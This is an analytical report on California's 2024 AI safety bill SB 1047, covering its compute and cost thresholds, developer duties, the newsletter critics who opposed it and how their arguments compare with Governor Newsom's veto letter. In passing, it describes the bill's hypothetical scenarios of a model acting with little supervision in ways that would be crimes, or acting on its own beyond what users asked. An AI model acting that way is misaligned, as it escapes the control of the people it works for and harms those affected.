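# Newsom's 2024 Veto of SB 1047 and the Newsletter Critics' Arguments

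## The bill, the newsletters that opposed it, and the veto message

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill addressing the danger that the most powerful AI models might help cause a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September and explained why in a short letter to the Senate.

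SB 1047 drew national attention, which is rare for a state bill, largely because of the industry's location. Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all in California. The opponents included members of Congress, investors, academics and a handful of newsletter writers, who were among the earliest to object. Several of the objections in Newsom's letter resemble theirs. How closely depends on what the bill would have required, which its supporters and opponents described very differently.

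### Which models the bill covered

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, such as additions and multiplications, is the model's training compute. Regulators find this measure convenient because a developer can estimate it before anyone can test what the finished model can do.

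The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set its computing threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the bill's definition, a computing cluster needed a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical peak, so a real run would take longer.

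The bill covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The two tests coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once computing gets cheaper than that, a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million and falls outside the bill. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation count every year, but the dollar figure was fixed in the statute and could change only with inflation. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have brought in any model that a company had trained from scratch for less than that amount. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, wanted this limit. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, promised that the duties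 would not apply to startups developing less potent models.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data, had its own threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties that came with it. Below that operation count, the original developer kept a duty of care over the modified copy, but the clause on modified copies applied only to those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a new covered model nor a modified copy under the bill. This may have been a drafting error, but it was relevant to many critics' concerns about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

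No existing model was publicly known to be covered by the bill. A June 2024 analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee described the models it targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill drew on concepts from the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

### What a developer had to do

The bill's main duties all concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did things that would be crimes if a person did them, as well as "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm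 from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, a developer needed cybersecurity good enough to keep sophisticated attackers from stealing or misusing the model. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

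The most important document was a written safety and security protocol, which the developer also had to have in place before training. It had to explain how the developer would test whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, what protections it would use, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of carrying it out, review it every year, and publish it, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The attorney general could demand the full version.

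Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who favoured the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its main effect would have been to require anyone spending $100 million on a model to choose, publish and follow a set of safety protocols. The bill did not specify the safety tests.

Further duties applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, so a company could not avoid them by keeping a model for its own commercial use. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

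The bill required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, where an earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance". In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare in the week after the veto, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) agreed that the bill would have created a negligence or product-liability regime for advanced AI that the state could enforce even where no specific harm had occurred. They also agreed that the language was vague, because nobody yet knew which tests would show that a developer had been careful, or how much help from a model amounted to materially enabling an attack. Wiener, by Kevin Frazier's account, did not regard the text as ambiguous. The bill did tell courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols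 of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive, so a company that matched its peers could still lose in court.

After a model's release, the bill required its developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2026, to check the developer's compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and give the attorney general the full version on request. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance that assessed the critical harms the model might cause. The developer also had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for.

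The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, ask whether the customer planned to train one, and be able to shut down the machines that customer was using.

### Enforcement, whistleblowers and the Board of Frontier Models

Under the bill, the attorney general would enforce the rules through civil suits. The largest fines for developers would apply only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. These fines were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or for an order to stop a breach, and could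 seek such an order even if no one had been harmed.

Developers could not stop employees from reporting to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punish them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the rules. Employees were also protected if they reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from a model too small for the rest of the bill to cover, even if the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks had the same protection. Each developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

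The bill would have created a new public body, the Board of Frontier Models ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day). The governor would appoint five of its nine members, including experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity and one person each from the AI industry and the open-source community. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two each. The Government Operations Agency would write the yearly updates to the compute threshold, the rules for auditors and the guidance on preventing critical harm, but none of these could take effect without the board's approval. The bill also provided for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, if the legislature funded the work.

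### From introduction to veto

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records the bill's passage as follows.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April, 23 April, 16 May | Three Senate committees approve it | 9–0, 11–0, 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it | 8–0 |
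| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee approves it | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly appropriations committee approves it | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The press releases Senator Scott Wiener's office issued on the day of each final vote have slightly different numbers from the later record, which is more reliable. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives the Assembly tally as 49–15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives the Senate tally as 29–9.

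Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though Wiener had by then accepted amendments that softened it. Many of those amendments came at the request of the AI company Anthropic, according to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. The increase in opposition fits Dean Ball's recollection on the podcast that the conversation picked up around May and became more intense over the summer, but it doesn't show whose arguments moved the senators.

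Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, one day before his deadline. An override required two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had won there. The legislature did not override the veto, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed.

### The newsletter critics

Ball also said on Rozenshtein and colleagues' podcast that much of the debate took place on Twitter and Substack, the newsletter platform, and that conventional media joined much later. He had an interest in saying so, as one of the people who started the debate, but the dates support his account, at least of his own part in it.

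Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a policy institute at George Mason University, and wrote the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He recalled in its post *SB 1047 is Amended* that he read the bill on the evening news of its text broke, stayed up until one in the morning, and wrote a post titled "California's Effort to Strangle AI". His main worries were that the regulator would be badly staffed and open to political pressure, and that developers would be held responsible for what others did with a general-purpose tool. In an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), Ball traced the bill to a small group who see AI as an existential risk, and called its scenarios "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". When a reader of Hyperdimensional asked what he would do instead,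 he put technical standards developed with industry and scientists first, followed by stronger cyber defences for government services.

Timothy B. Lee is a journalist with a master's degree in computer science who has written for the *Washington Post* and *Ars Technica*. His Understanding AI article, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, reported from an evening at the startup accelerator Y Combinator where Wiener faced a sceptical crowd. It raised a narrower concern than Ball's, that liability might persuade companies such as Meta to stop releasing open-weight models, on which many startups depend. Lee was reporting critics' fears, and he counts as a critic mainly because his headline stated this one without attributing it to anyone else.

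Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the online-course company Coursera, is by far the best known of the four in AI research. He published a letter to developers, *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, on the site of his education company DeepLearning.AI. Ng thought the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He also asked how developers were supposed to state what harms their model might cause when leading researchers could not agree.

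Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future and wrote the newsletter *From the New World*, was the most combative of the newsletter critics. In *Block SB 1047*, he described the bill as the work of "an extreme ideology" backed by wealthy donors. He wanted the state to punish misuse of AI and leave research free.

Ball and Chau shared a suspicion of the movement behind the bill that is much less visible in Lee's reporting. Will Rinehart, another commentator from the policy institutes, says in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (Rinehart, 2024) that he had been writing on the bill since May. Mowshowitz and Alexander both supported the bill in their newsletters.

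### The veto message in order

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, began with a two-sentence summary of the bill, naming the duties on developers, the duties on providers of computing power and the Board of Frontier Models. He then made these claims, in this order:

1. California leads the world in AI, with 32 of the 50 leading companies, and he takes seriously the responsibility to regulate the industry. The legislature had sent him several other "thoughtful proposals" on current risks such as deepfakes and threats to privacy.
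2. The key question in the debate is whether the threshold for regulation should depend on a model's cost and the number of computations behind it, or whether the state should evaluate actual risks whatever the size.
3. Because SB 1047 dealt only with the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security".
4. Smaller, specialised models may turn out to be as dangerous as the covered ones, or more so, and the bill might meanwhile curtail useful innovation.
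5. The bill took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. It applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.
6. The state cannot wait for a catastrophe, and it needs safety protocols and enforceable consequences. But it should not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".
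7. California may well have to act without Congress, and he rejects the view that it has no role in national security risks, but what it does must rest on evidence and science.

Newsom closed by citing work he thought met that standard, including guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and his administration's study of threats to infrastructure. He also promised to work with the legislature on something better.

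On the same day as the veto letter, Newsom said in an emailed announcement that he was working with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on guardrails for generative AI, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. That announcement is separate from the letter, as are his public remarks from earlier in September.

### Comparing the two sets of arguments

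To say that Newsom "agreed with the critics" can mean several things, so each of his objections is compared here with similar-sounding criticism on three points: whether the critic identified the same defect, gave the same reason for calling it a defect, and proposed the same remedy. An argument counts as adopted if the defect and the reason both match. The remedy is considered separately because people can agree about what is wrong with a bill and still disagree about what a legislature should do next. For example, two people may both object that a speed limit applies only to lorries, when one wants it extended to cars and the other wants it repealed.

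A critic's argument can have reached Newsom only if it was published before 29 September 2024, which rules out much useful material. For example, Ball told Rozenshtein and colleagues on a podcast that OpenAI's o1 models undermine a threshold based only on training compute, because they improve their answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question. The objection is pertinent, but the podcast appeared on 4 October, so the objection counts here only if Ball or someone else had made it earlier.

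The legislature also amended the bill ten times between March and August, so a criticism that was accurate in April may no longer have applied to the version that reached the governor in September. Ball's April email attacked a requirement to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no "hazardous capability". The final bill contains neither the perjury clause nor that term. He also attacked the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024) explained that the February version placed it within the Department of Technology, but the final bill replaced it with a board outside that department. Ng's letter is closer to the final bill, because two of the provisions he quoted survived almost word for word, though the perjury clause he attached to one of them did not. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's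 AI safety bill* (2024) warned Newsom that opponents had misdescribed the shutdown requirement, the meaning of perjury and the range of developers that the bill covered.

Even if a newsletter had made exactly the same argument before the veto, that would not show that Newsom or his staff got it there. He was hearing the same objections from other people. Li, the expert whom Newsom named in his announcement, had argued publicly that the bill would "stifle innovation" and harm open-source development, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. In From the New World, Chau listed House Science Committee Democrats, Berkeley's Ion Stoica and open letters from hundreds of startups as being on his side. The critics also read and recommended one another (Chau, for example, sent his readers to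 Ball for an account of the amendments), so four newsletters making the same point are not four independent sources for it. Some objections are simply obvious, such as that a bill covering only models that cost over $100 million leaves out cheaper ones.

The letter is weak evidence on this question because a veto message is a public justification, and a governor can choose its reasons for how they will sound to legislators, voters and companies. Alan Rozenshtein, who had opposed the bill on federalism grounds, said on the podcast that he could read the letter a million times and still not learn why Newsom acted. Better evidence would be a record of contact between the governor's office and a critic, a distinctive phrase that appeared first in a newsletter, or a shared mistake. Two readers can reach a sound objection separately, but if Newsom had repeated an error about the bill that was circulating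 on Substack, a common source would be much more likely.

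## The objection that the bill covered only the largest models

Newsom first objected that SB 1047 regulated AI models by their cost and the computing power used to train them rather than by their actual risks. He argued that the bill therefore missed smaller, specialised models that "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and so could mislead the public.

Newsom claimed that cheap models can be as dangerous as expensive ones and that a partial law would make people complacent. His letter contains no evidence for either claim. The sentence about smaller models ends with "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", which has no clear link to the words before it. Newsom presumably meant that the bill would slow useful work on large models and miss dangerous work on small ones.

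Newsom described the bill's coverage correctly, and its text supports his objection more strongly than he argued. Because the $100 million floor was fixed, the yearly updates to the operation count could not have brought a cheap but dangerous model under the bill. The bill also would have required the Government Operations Agency, when setting the counts, to consider the computing power used to train covered models that seemed likely to cause critical harm. It did not require the agency to consider dangerous models below the threshold, though academics, companies or open-source developers could have raised them. The whistleblower clause applied to small models, but only at companies that also developed a covered one, so an employee of a biology startup with no covered model could not have used it to report an alarming small model.

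The bill used both computing power and actual risk, so Newsom was wrong to treat them as alternatives. Computing power determined which developers had to test their models for critical harm. Whether they could then release a model depended on the risk that remained.

Specialists who defend compute thresholds generally want regulators to use them as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published in June 2024, calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because compute is an indirect sign of a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect sign of the harm it will cause. The paper therefore advises against using compute directly in high-stakes decisions but approves of using it to find models that need a closer look. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also treats compute as a first filter, which regulators could combine with capability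 tests or a count of users. Newsom's objection still holds only for models below the threshold, which the filter would miss.

### What the newsletters had complained about

The newsletter critics complained that the bill could cover too many models. In May 2024, just after the Senate passed an early version, Dean Ball explained its coverage in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with less computing that matched such a model on "relevant benchmarks", which the text did not name. A model that fell short on the benchmarks could still be covered if it had "similar general capability", and Ball said nobody knew what that meant. The regulator in that version, the Frontier Model Division, could also issue new thresholds, which Ball thought might widen its jurisdiction over time.

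The early version of the bill based coverage partly on what a model could do, so it came closer than the vetoed version to the standard Newsom asked for in September. Ball attacked those clauses, and the legislature removed them. The final bill used a cruder test that covered fewer models, and Newsom then faulted it for basing coverage only on size.

Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, started from nearly the same premise as Newsom and reached the opposite conclusion. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, predicted that models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match the abilities of a model trained with that many. Newsom would later say that the bill would therefore miss them, but Midha said that the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models" and hurt startups. Midha's conclusion doesn't follow if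 the threshold is only a count of operations, because a model that needs fewer operations stays below it. It would follow under the clauses on benchmarks and similar capability that Ball had attacked. Cheaper computing could also have carried more startups past 10^26 operations, but the $100 million floor, already among the amendments when Midha spoke, would have kept them out.

Midha thought the floor had the same basic flaw, because nobody had said whether a model's cost included researchers' salaries, data, human feedback or earlier training runs. The final text settled much of this by counting only the computing used in training, at average cloud prices.

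Ball makes his broader case against such rules in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He argues that startups and universities have reason to do more with less computing, as do Chinese companies that export controls have cut off from the best chips. A threshold gives them another reason, because developers who stay below it avoid scrutiny. Here Ball does share Newsom's doubt that computing power is the right thing to measure, but his argument does not depend on small models being dangerous.

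None of the four newsletter critics argued in their main posts against the bill that small models are dangerous too. The argument would have been odd coming from them, since anyone who doubts that a $100 million model could help kill thousands of people has little reason to fear a $2 million one. Ball had called the bill's scenarios science fiction, Brian Chau wanted the state to leave research alone, and Andrew Ng wanted to regulate applications of AI but not the underlying technology.

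Sara Hooker, who headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere, came closer to Newsom's argument, objecting to compute as a measure of risk for the same reason he did. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), published in July while the bill was in the Assembly, she wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She also thought that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities emerge at which scale.

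They differ on the remedy. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, suggests thresholds that change with the technology, clearer rules for counting operations, and other ways of choosing which models to examine. SB 1047 already provided for yearly updates to its threshold. Newsom did not cite Hooker, and the phrase "false sense of security" is too common to trace to anyone.

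### Pelosi's thanks

Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the bill, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", in a post that Zvi reproduced. Newsom had just faulted the bill for leaving out the kind of models that small entrepreneurs and academics build. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noted the mismatch, writing that the bill exempted small models as a way of exempting small companies and that California's Democrats did not seem to be trying very hard to show a common principle.

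Pelosi's praise makes sense on one reading. If the bill had discouraged Meta from releasing its models, as the critics in Timothy B. Lee's article feared, the startups and university labs that build on them would have suffered even though the law placed no duties on them. Supporters correctly answered, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the great majority of startups would have "little or no new duties", but this did not address what Meta might do. Newsom did not mention open-weight models, so Pelosi's reason for welcoming the veto is closer to the newsletters' than to his.

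Ball also welcomed the veto, but for a reason at odds with Newsom's. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the next day, he called the governor wise because the bill was "biting off more than it could chew". He thought the public had seriously debated only one of the bill's major provisions, the liability rules. He did not address Newsom's point about small models.

### Whether a narrow bill calls for a veto

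Zvi replied to Newsom on 1 October that if the bill covered too few models, the obvious remedy was a bill that covered more. Alan Rozenshtein, who had opposed the bill himself, made the same point on the Lawfare podcast that Friday. He accepted that a law for large models alone could give false reassurance, but thought this was, if anything, a reason to regulate every model, which would do more harm to the innovation Newsom wanted to protect. Michael Cohen, whom Zvi quoted, pointed out that the legislature could have started with the bigger models and extended the law later.

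Newsom could answer that he wanted a different measure and that no change in the numbers would have satisfied him, which is probably the fairest reading of the letter. But somebody must still decide which developers have to evaluate their models before anyone knows how dangerous the models are. If every developer has to, the smallest pay the most in proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that testing, paperwork and an outside audit cost $2 million a year. That is about 1.3 percent of the training cost of a $150 million model, and 100 percent of the training cost of a $2 million one. The journalist Kelsey Piper, also quoted by Zvi, called keeping barriers to entry low for startups a very good reason to treat the most expensive models differently.

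Newsom could also answer that a partial law is sometimes worse than none. Legislators who believe they have dealt with AI may not return to it, and developers may move their work to models just under the threshold, as Ball expected. These effects would justify a veto only if they outweighed the benefit of safety protocols for the models the bill covered, which he did not try to show. A veto prevents false reassurance, but it also leaves the largest models without those protocols. Newsom later signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold.

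An amendment could have narrowed the gap while keeping compute as a test. The White House's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. SB 1047 used the higher figure but had no lower threshold for biology models. If small biology models were the worry, the legislature could have copied the order's lower threshold and waived the bill's $100 million training-cost minimum for them.

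A law that also covered small models might have been worse for small developers. Zvi pointed out that SB 1047 assessed a model by what it added to information already available, and that it required only reasonable care. He expected a law based on the danger of small models to set absolute standards, because most of the AI bills Newsom had signed that season required companies to do or prevent something outright.

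### Three invented models

Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 operations, the price at which the bill's cost and computing tests coincide. One company spends $150 million training a general chatbot, which takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A startup spends $2 million training a model on genetic data, which takes 2 × 10^24. A third company downloads the chatbot and spends $40 million, or 4 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuning it.

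| Invented model | SB 1047 | Ball's view in 2024 | Newsom's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, $150 million | In: it passes both tests | Transparency about safety plans, but no liability for what users do with it | The bill imposes strict standards on it because it is large, even where it performs basic functions |
| Biology model, $2 million | Out, whatever operation count the agency sets | No new rule until there is evidence of harm | Possibly as dangerous as the chatbot, so leaving it out may mislead the public |
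| The chatbot after $40 million of fine-tuning | In: the third company takes on a developer's duties | The first company should not answer for what others do with its model | Not mentioned; the general principle would be to look at its actual risks |

Ball never discussed these cases, so his column is inferred from positions he took on the podcast and in his posts. The letter doesn't discuss modified models either. Ball and Newsom disagree outright about the biology model. Ball would have left it alone, while Newsom treated its absence from the bill as a reason to reject the bill.

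The example also shows a weakness in the bill that Newsom could have cited but did not. If the price of computing halved, the same chatbot would cost $75 million to train, and the bill would no longer cover it even though its capabilities were the same.

The bill's threshold for fine-tuning was also high. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training. For the chatbot, that is under 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or $1.5 million, and the bill's threshold was twenty times higher. So if the chatbot's weights were public, someone could retrain it on data about pathogens for less than the price of the biology model without becoming a developer under the bill. The bill did require the original company's safety protocol to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications. A rule for large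 models can therefore reduce the danger from some cheap models derived from them, but not from a model that someone trains cheaply from the start.

### Ball's partial defence and OpenAI's o1

On the Lawfare podcast, Ball called the letter very confusing and full of contradictions, but he thought Newsom was right "to a certain extent" about how hard it is to identify the right threshold. His example was o1, a series of models that OpenAI had released in mid-September. Most chatbots then started answering immediately, but an o1 model first spent between ten seconds and two minutes writing thousands of words of reasoning that the user did not see.

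SB 1047 counted only the calculations performed in training, not those a model performs while answering, known as inference. Ball described OpenAI's o1 as basically GPT-4, trained to make good use of extra time when answering. He thought the o1 series would not have triggered the bill and that the smallest version, o1-mini, might be far below the threshold, though OpenAI had not published the details. Yet o1 led the benchmarks. Kevin Frazier also cited OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which he said did well after training on a smaller and better set of data, but he gave no figures.

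The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42* contained evidence on the same point, although the centre's affiliated action fund had co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI had found that o1 improved logarithmically with both more training and more time to think, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing. For example, if ten times the thinking added five points to a test score, the next five would take a hundred times the original amount. Longer inference can thus substitute for a larger training run, but the computing it requires grows quickly and is needed again for every question.

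The gains were still large. In competitive programming, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had ranked in the 11th. OpenAI also rated o1's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as medium, up from low for GPT-4o. The centre took this to mean that the models could now give experts meaningful help, but a medium rating did not trigger OpenAI's safety commitments.

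Strong models below the threshold were normal in 2024, since no known model had yet reached it. The law firm Foley (2024) reported in July that the largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, half the bill's figure. o1 would undermine the bill only if longer inference gave models below 10^26 operations the dangerous abilities that legislators expected only above it. By OpenAI's own measure, the move from low to medium was a step in that direction.

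Ball's example also supports a different point from Newsom's. Newsom wrote about smaller, specialised models, whereas o1 was a general-purpose series from one of the largest developers. The o1 models came out about two weeks before the veto, so the governor's office could have had them in mind, but Newsom did not mention them in his letter.

### Whether computing power still tracks danger

The best defence of the threshold is that it could give the state early warning of new dangers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. If so, a rule for the largest models provides that warning even if cheaper models catch up later.

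That pattern has since weakened at the top of the industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. GPT-5 was nonetheless more capable. But OpenAI has enormous resources, so the comparison is poor evidence that a small developer could do the same.

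Distillation is a more direct route to small, capable models. A developer has a large "teacher" model generate answers and trains a smaller "student" model to imitate them. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher and still fall below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. The firm doubted that developers could avoid regulation this way, because the EU's AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators. The final version of SB 1047 had no such provision. Because a student is a new model, it would also seem to fall outside the bill's rules on modified copies. The early clause on benchmarks, which Ball had criticised, might have covered it. Ashwinee Panda, whom Zvi quoted, called Newsom's remark about small models "remarkably prescient" because of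 distillation. However, a distilled model needs a teacher, so its developer's tests of the larger model could still give some warning.

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became the standard example of achieving more with less computing power. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, van der Geest (2025) wrote that its model outperformed others without massive computing resources, and concluded that regulators who relied mainly on compute thresholds were missing the bigger picture. But in September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, reported that DeepSeek's best open-weight models trailed the leading American models, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. The government has an interest in finding an American lead, but cyberattacks are among the critical harms that SB 1047 named, and in cyber tasks the companies with more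 computing power were ahead.

How much this matters depends on how long a dangerous ability takes to spread from expensive models to cheap ones. A rule for large models would give governments time to prepare if the delay were two years, but very little if it were two months. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns that if small models became dangerously powerful, regulators could no longer rely on compute thresholds, and the models would be easier to hide from them. Neither GPT-5 nor DeepSeek's models fit the case Newsom described, a small specialised model as dangerous as the largest general ones.

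A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will have passed 10^26 training operations by the end of 2028 and 165 will have passed 10^25, with more models added each year than the year before. Ball had worried in May 2024 about a regulator that widened its own reach, but a fixed threshold would have covered more models without anyone deciding to widen it. SB 1047's cost test would have slowed this growth as computing got cheaper.

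## The objection that the bill ignored how AI is used

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet held large systems to strict standards even for their "most basic functions". Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, reporters whom Zvi quoted, gave the example that a small model may help run an electrical grid or handle medical records, while a large one may do nothing riskier than customer service.

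Newsom was right that the bill had no test of this kind. In the California Legislature's final text, none of a developer's duties depended on the industry in which someone used the model. Organisations that deployed a model had no duties under the bill unless they also retrained it on a very large scale. The bill also voided any contract that made a customer take over the developer's liability in return for access.

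### What the bill required for basic functions

Zvi answered the complaint about basic functions by saying that the bill "does not restrict functions at all". In his account, the bill's only test was whether a model was safe to release, and a developer who passed it was "in the clear".

The bill's text supports Newsom's point about functions. Suppose a company trains a covered model and uses it only to answer questions about its customers' bills. Before starting, the company would have to carry out the bill's risk assessment and take reasonable care over safeguards. The bill set no standard for the billing answers themselves, so slow or wrong answers would not violate it. A shop that licensed the same model for its own billing would have no duties under SB 1047.

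Contrary to Zvi's claim, a developer's duties would have continued after release. While the model stayed in use, the developer would have had to re-evaluate its safeguards and undergo an audit every year, submit compliance statements, and report safety incidents. It would also have had to keep its test records for five years after withdrawing the model.

Under the bill, a developer might have had to reconsider a model's risk when building a new product on it. The bill treated a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a "derivative" and barred developers from releasing derivatives that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that connected its chatbot to tools for running code would therefore have had to consider what the combination could do, though it would not have had to file a new compliance statement at launch. The bill's requirements thus depended partly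 on what a developer connected a model to, but not on the industry in which a customer used it.

Newsom's sentence is true in that the billing company would have had the same duties as a company whose model helps design drugs, because the bill judged a model by what it could do. But calling this a burden on basic functions is misleading, since the company would have had the same duties if it had closed the billing service and used the model for something else. Zvi pointed out that rules attached to functions are the ones that burden basic functions. If the state regulated billing software, for example, the shop would have paperwork too.

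### Narayanan and Kapoor on safety and context

The idea behind Newsom's complaint had been circulating for almost a year. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches AI, made an early version of it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He described the most capable models as general-purpose computing devices, and said guaranteeing they could do no harm would be like building a computer that nobody could use to email a blackmail threat. In the same month, Willison (2023) posted a remark by the AI researcher François Chollet, who compared limits on a model's computing power to limits on the number of transistors in an electronic device. Chollet thought some harmful applications might need regulation, but not the technology itself.

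The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They published it in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, since renamed AI as Normal Technology. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) publicised it that March, six months before the veto.

The critics' main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful file or web page. The email may contain only a reminder that a project deadline is close and a request to open the attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model has no access to it. To refuse every phishing request, a model would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails, including marketing emails.

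They make a similar argument about biological weapons. They say that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and that the harder steps are getting the materials, growing the cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions a would-be attacker would ask along the way are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering to be sure of never helping an attacker.

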